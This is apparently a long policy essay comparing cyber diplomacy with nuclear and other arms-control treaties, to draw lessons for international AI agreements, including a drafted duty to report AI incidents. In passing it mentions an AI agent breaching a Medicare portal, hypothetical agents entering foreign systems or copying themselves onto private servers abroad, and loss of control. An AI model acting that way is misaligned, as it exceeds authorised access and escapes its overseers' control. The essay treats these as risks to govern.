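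The premise about danger therefore matches what governments now believe fairly well, but it is the least stable of the five premises. In cyberspace it held for more than two decades.

### A slow process and a fast technology

The negotiations ended in July 2025 after twenty-one years. The eleven norms remain usable partly because they are so general, although Lewis notes that they do not address cloud computing or AI.

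A numerical limit on training would become outdated much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. If negotiators set the limit at the size of today's largest run and took two years to agree, the largest run would by then be about twenty-five times their limit. They would have to ask companies to withdraw models already on sale or reopen negotiations over a higher limit. Inspectors would have a similar problem. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so an agency that visited once a year could miss the whole project.

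AI changes so quickly that specific wording in an agreement could soon be out of date, which gives diplomats a reason to prefer vague wording even when they trust one another. In the cyber talks, negotiators used vague wording mainly to cover disagreement. It would therefore be harder in AI talks to tell whether a negotiator who asks for vague wording wants the text to last or wants to avoid a commitment.

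### What one history can show

The cyber talks combined hostile great powers, secret operations, weak verification and moderate fear. It is impossible to tell from these talks alone which factor mattered most, because nobody can rerun them with inspectors, or after a cyberattack that killed thousands. Hatz reports the same difficulty in research on nuclear history, where scholars have one sequence of events and no way to see the alternatives. Hatz thinks such precedents are still useful as warnings, even where the two technologies differ.

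Other agreements help to separate the causes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements and describes a compliance problem in each.

| Arrangement | How members check compliance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency | International inspections | Iran hid nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
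| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Mutual inspections, satellites and data exchanges | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspections | Syria used chemical weapons and lost some of its rights as a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary information, with no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme until defectors exposed it |
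| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Shared information | Other members accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |

The most useful comparison is between the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Both are binding bans on weapons that most states regard with horror, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the biological convention. That convention's history suggests that the binding treaty Russia favored as a remedy for weak cyber norms would have changed little without a way to check compliance.

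The Iranian and Russian cases show, though, that inspections were not always enough. The sample also contains only completed agreements, so it cannot show how often talks fail.

AI falls between the nuclear and cyber cases. Like nuclear technology, it could give states great power and do them great harm, and it depends on a physical ingredient that few firms can make. For AI that ingredient is chips, which emit no radiation for a detector to find. Like cyber tools, AI models are easy to copy, change quickly and belong mostly to companies. The nuclear precedent fits best while frontier training needs enormous data centres, and fits less well as that requirement falls. Governments may not fear AI enough to verify a limit on it until training needs much less hardware, which would make verification much harder.

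### The Paris Peace Forum's kinder verdict

Not everyone regards the cyber record as a warning. Rice and Lindsey Curtet, in their report for the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that convenes governments and companies, treat it as a partial model for AI. They find it a closer match than aviation, chemical or nuclear governance, because cyber and AI both change fast and share technical foundations. They credit cyber diplomacy with four achievements:

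- forums that build trust through consensus
- agreement that international law applies
- a growing role for companies, researchers and campaign groups
- practical cooperation among specialists

Against these they set slow negotiations, trouble deciding which threats come first, a patchwork of overlapping rules, and weak enforcement.

The case for practical cooperation is the strongest. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has sixty-eight members, and since 2017 an Interpol centre has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries. But this work took place mostly outside the UN security talks and targeted criminals, whom most governments want caught. That makes it a good precedent for cooperation against people who misuse AI, but a poor one for limits on what governments and their leading companies build. The claim about a growing role for outsiders is weaker now than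 it was in February 2025, because states have since blocked more than half the applicants to the new cyber forum.

The forum also surveyed supporters of the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace, and fifty people replied. It asked what cyber policy could teach AI governance, and two main answers made up 65 per cent of the total. One was that treaties and frameworks matter for harmonising laws and encouraging cooperation. The other was that more inclusive and transparent arrangements are needed because of persistent problems in multilateral forums, such as distrust and uneven participation. Another 16 per cent of answers were that existing frameworks should be updated to close gaps, 13 per cent that strong international regulation is essential, and only 6 per cent that meaningful progress is hard to achieve in multilateral forums.

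That last figure is weak evidence of success. People who had given up on cyber diplomacy were unlikely to belong to the Paris Call community, and someone troubled by distrust among states could choose the answer about persistent problems instead. The respondents came from twenty countries, mostly in Europe and North America, so readers can learn little from the survey about opinion in China or most of the developing world. The forum's funders include Microsoft and the security company Trend Micro, both of which have an interest in how governments regulate the field.

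The study's scope matters more than its sample, because Rice and Lindsey Curtet examine only the deliberate use of AI to do harm, mainly in cyberattacks, and exclude malfunctions. The comparison with cyber diplomacy is close for AI-assisted hacking, since the attackers, the targets and often the responsible officials are the same. They do not test the comparison for loss of control, the risk that gives a government the clearest reason to restrain its own developers.

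## Agreement designs that might avoid the cyber pattern

Some weaknesses of the cyber norms came from how states wrote them and which forums they used, and AI negotiators could choose differently. Current proposals contain five such choices: a narrow promise, checks and penalties agreed at the same time, a small founding group, a single forum or a clear division of work among several, and a set date for revision.

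### A narrow promise that outsiders can check

States have argued for years over terms in the eleven norms such as "knowingly" and "critical infrastructure", so an accused government can often claim to have complied. A narrower promise would leave less to argue about. In his article for RUSI, James Lewis proposes one for cyberspace, under which governments would agree not to hide malware in another country's infrastructure during peacetime to disrupt it later. This would close the gap that norm (f) leaves for such pre-positioning.

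Lewis's proposal is narrow, but outsiders could only partly check compliance. It covers only sabotage, and an investigator who finds a foreign intruder in a power company's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage. The 2015 US–China pledge on trade secrets also depended on purpose, and Lewis thinks it collapsed partly because China argued that stealing commercial technology to build up its own industry counted as national security. A ban on any foreign code in the systems that control a power grid would be easier to apply, but intelligence agencies would oppose it because they would lose access they use for spying. Lewis sees no room for a new UN norm at present and suggests only that states start discussing one.

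The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best precedent for a narrow promise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The ban held, but the superpowers moved their testing underground and tested more than before. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly push developers towards whatever methods it left out.

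Some American and Chinese security experts have made proposals specific to AI. They warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals: putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Only the hotline would be easy to check, because either side could test it by calling.

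### Checks and consequences in the same text

States adopted the cyber norms without agreeing on verification or penalties, and a decade later the norms still have neither. Governments that want to keep their cyber tools have little reason to add either one now. If negotiators put an AI agreement's rules, verification and penalties in one text, they have to agree on all three before anyone signs.

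The most complete example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and they think that building it soon could plausibly lead to human extinction. Their draft is therefore far stricter than anything governments have discussed. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², restrict research that would make training more efficient, and have inspectors monitor AI chips.

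If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. A state that took this last step would have to publish what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

These threats are credible mainly against weaker states. Even if a treaty permitted it, no government is likely to bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. An executive council would review each use of force, but the United States and China would be its only members at first, so no neutral party could judge a dispute between them. Lewis recommends that states take more cyber cases to the UN Security Council, whose decisions are binding, but both countries have a veto there.

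The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that no Security Council member could veto. The sanctions would return thirty days after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018. It also works only if the accused government has a benefit that others can take away, so an AI agreement would need a comparable benefit, such as access to advanced chips.

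### A few capable states first

In the UN cyber talks, any of 193 governments could block a text, though perhaps only fifty had offensive tools to give up. A smaller founding group could agree on more, provided other states had a fair way to join later.

Lewis's model is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven countries started in 1987 and which now has thirty-five members. They check one another through shared intelligence. But every member must agree to admit a new one, and China, which applied in 2004, has still not been admitted. An AI group that admitted members by vote could exclude one of the two countries that matter most, so it would be safer to publish membership conditions that any state can meet.

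The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent for expanding membership. It could take effect with only eleven parties, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every UN member joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first inspection guidelines covered only research and small power reactors. The agency now has 178 members and far more intrusive inspections. Its history is good evidence for starting with modest rules, but not for starting with few members, since dozens of countries helped found it.

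Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China might reach their superintelligence agreement step by step. They present this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two presidents declare some uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification |
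| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Other states begin voluntary disclosures |
| 3 | They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect, with other states taking part |
| 5 | Governments use the halt to work on controlling AI, preventing misuse and managing unemployment |
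| 6 | The world develops superintelligence safely |

By December 2026, the two governments had announced one item from stage 2, the incident channel, without making the declaration in stage 1.

The hardest step is from stage 2 to stage 3. The first two stages require declarations and disclosures that would be unusually frank but would let both countries keep building. In stage 3 they would negotiate a ban on new training runs above a threshold that several models had already passed by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the ban would permit. Disclosure might build enough trust for this step, but it could also reassure each government enough that it goes no further. The cyber talks have stayed at roughly that point, having produced a contact directory but no limits.

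Other states would also have little say. They could join the agreement and recommend changes, but only the executive council could amend it, and the draft sets no conditions for a seat on the council. Countries that already fear rules written in Washington and Beijing would have good reason to object.

### One forum, or an agreed division of work

Cyber diplomats merged their rival tracks in 2025, but a similar merger is unlikely for AI. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes that it is not yet clear whether the summits and UN bodies are coming together into something coherent. Tech Policy Press quotes Anja Kaspersen of IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, as saying that the fragments exist but the "middleware" to connect them doesn't.

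Several proposals would give the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance a clearer role:

- Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a Global AI Governance Roadmap to connect existing efforts, instead of another declaration of principles.
- In September, the Center on International Cooperation urged states to make progress between the yearly sessions and singled out the protection of children as a promising theme.
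- Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, advises governments neither to avoid security nor to let it take over. He would have them aim for national rules that differ but remain compatible.
- World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* recommends trusted channels for sharing news of safety incidents quickly, and networks in which governments learn from one another between annual meetings.

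The Dialogue meets for only two days a year, so it seems better suited to the learning networks and compatible rules than to urgent alerts. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes traditional international institutions, including the new UN bodies on AI, as increasingly ill-suited to an unpredictable global AI crisis. A sensible division would leave evidence to the UN's scientific panel, training and broad discussion to the Dialogue, and alerts to an office that is open around the clock. Military uses would still need a separate forum, since the Dialogue excludes them.

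International organisations already divide work this way for radiation emergencies. Under a joint plan, the International Atomic Energy Agency coordinates the response, the World Health Organization advises on health, and the World Meteorological Organization forecasts where the wind will carry the fallout. Their tasks hardly overlap, so they have little reason to compete. In AI, by contrast, both the UN and China's new organisation want to train officials from developing countries. The United States also resists giving the UN a larger role.

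Shared personnel are a weak substitute for a formal division of work between forums. In July 2026, EU Cyber Direct said that Egriselda López's leading role in both the cyber and AI talks offered an unusual chance to connect them, but warned that a shared chair does not provide a plan for doing so. Her mandate at the Dialogue ended with the summary she and her co-chair published that September. Even a formal division would last only while governments accepted it. A government that expected to lose in the assigned forum could take its proposal elsewhere, as Russia did with cybercrime.

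### Review dates and technical triggers

The eleven norms have not changed since 2015, and Lewis would like states to update them for cloud computing and AI. The UN's permanent cyber forum will hold a review conference in its fifth year, but EU Cyber Direct calls this a "revision point, not a sunset clause", because states will review how the forum works, not whether it continues. If they don't agree on any changes, the forum and the norms stay as they are.

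An agreement that expires unless governments renew it would put more pressure on them, but they might let it lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require a review conference every three years. A technical body would also test newly trained models to see whether the agreement's limits were still low enough. It could then change technical definitions without amending the treaty, though the executive council could veto its changes.

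The interval between reviews matters because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² in three years, which is below the threshold for the ban but still subject to monitoring. After five years it would need about 4 × 10²¹, too little to require any approval. The restrictions on research are supposed to slow this trend, but if they failed, a five-year review like the cyber forum's would come too late.

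The Montreal Protocol is again the best precedent. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. The parties agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and in 1990 to end it. But industry was developing substitutes, so tighter limits cost less than a lower training limit would cost an AI company. A trigger can also fail if one member can block updates, as Russia has reportedly done in the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports.

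### A draft duty to report AI incidents

A duty to notify other states of serious AI incidents is a good test of all five choices, because it would burden governments much less than a limit on training. Al-Sayed suggests the US–China incident channel could follow the American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, if the two governments avoid the centres' limitations (*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, 2026).

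Two existing agreements offer a starting point. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires immediate notice of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation to another country. The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed an outbreak as a possible international emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cite both agreements.

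In plain words, a commitment for AI might read:

1. **Trigger.** A government must send a notice when an AI system developed or run under its jurisdiction has entered, without permission, a computer system that belongs to another government or runs another country's critical infrastructure, and no government ordered the intrusion. The duty applies even if the system did no damage.
2. **Deadline.** The developer or operator must tell its own government within 24 hours of finding good evidence. That government must tell the affected state within another 24 hours, or at once if the AI entered a military or nuclear system. A fuller report must follow within 30 days.
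3. **Recipient.** The notice goes to an official contact in the affected state who is on duty around the clock, with a copy to a small secretariat that records the time.
4. **Protected information.** The notice must state which systems the AI entered, when, what it did there and whether it has stopped. It may leave out model weights, source code and training methods. The recipient may use the notice only to deal with the incident, and sending one admits no legal fault.
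5. **Check.** Developers must keep records of what their AI agents do for a year. A state that suspects a hidden incident may ask about it, and the other government must answer within 24 hours. If the answer does not settle the matter, each state picks one expert and those two pick a third. The three may read the records at the developer's premises, and report only whether the duty applied and who knew what when.
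6. **Consequence.** If the experts find that a government knew and stayed silent, the secretariat publishes the finding. The affected state may then treat the intrusion as that government's own act when choosing a peaceful response. If the developer hid the incident, other members may bar it from new public contracts for a year.

The trigger is narrower than the US proposal, which covers incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Under the US wording, each government could decide that an embarrassing incident did not qualify. Unauthorised entry is easier to establish because the victim often has records. Members would still need to list in advance which sectors they count as critical infrastructure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their reporting rules cover near misses. The draft leaves out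 failed attempts because a small state could not handle that many messages, but members could report them in a yearly summary.

The deadline is stricter than some existing rules for AI companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the EU's code of practice, which gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes companies less afraid to report. If the draft had applied to OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, Australia would have heard about the breach by mid-August 2026, almost four weeks earlier than it did, but OpenAI would not have found the breach sooner.

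The check is the most useful clause and the one negotiators are most likely to drop. It is modeled on the International Health Regulations, which let the World Health Organization (WHO) ask a government about unofficial reports and expect a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. China faced no penalty under the regulations for the delay, which is a reason for an AI agreement to attach a consequence to late replies.

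Even with the check, a government could pass off a spying operation as an accident, or order a developer to alter its records. Intelligence agencies would probably not accept the duty unless it exempted operations that a government ordered. The contract ban would have little effect between the United States and China, which buy little AI from each other for government use. Suspending an offender from the channel would be worse, since it would cut off warnings to a country that might need them.

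A small group could start easily because the United States and China could adopt the text for the channel they have already announced. Any other state could then join by naming a contact, answering a test message and requiring its developers to report. Countries without leading developers would receive warnings and give up almost nothing, so membership would probably grow quickly. But an American ally would get nothing from the first version unless it joined.

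The secretariat would handle alerts and send the Global Dialogue a yearly summary without company secrets, while states would continue to use the UN's cyber directory for ordinary hacking. These roles could overlap, because a victim may not know at first whether a person or an AI agent broke in. A message through either channel should therefore count as notice.

The draft text has no review date. A review every two years would suit the pace of the technology, with an earlier one if a serious incident fell outside the trigger. For example, the trigger currently covers only governments and critical infrastructure, so it would not apply to an AI agent that copied itself onto rented private servers abroad.

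### Can design make up for missing political will?

Sceptics can object that these designs assume political will that is missing. States knew about verification when they left it out of the cyber norms. Governments that would accept inspectors, penalties and binding updates are already willing to restrain themselves, and the others will reject or weaken the design. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

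One reply is that design changes how much will an agreement needs. Suppose a government would gain a benefit *B* if its rival complied, expects compliance with probability *q*, and gives up *C* by complying itself. It should accept if

*q* × *B* > *C*

With a benefit of 10, a burden of 4 and a 30 per cent chance of compliance, the expected benefit is only 3, so the government refuses. If checks raise the chance to 60 per cent, the expected benefit is 6 and the government accepts, even though it is no more concerned about the danger. But if the inspections also expose secrets and raise the burden to 7, it refuses again. Verification therefore helps only when it raises the expected benefit by more than it raises the burden.

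The reply is fairly convincing for the duty to report incidents, because states give up little by complying and victims can detect some breaches themselves. The objection is much stronger for a halt to frontier training, because states would give up military and economic power that no clause can restore. Both governments would have to believe that the danger was very large before agreeing to a halt.

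Design work may still be useful before governments are willing to bind themselves. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. The accident persuaded governments to accept binding rules, which the guidelines had not done. That summer, government experts drew on the guidelines to draft a binding convention in about four weeks, and it took effect in October.
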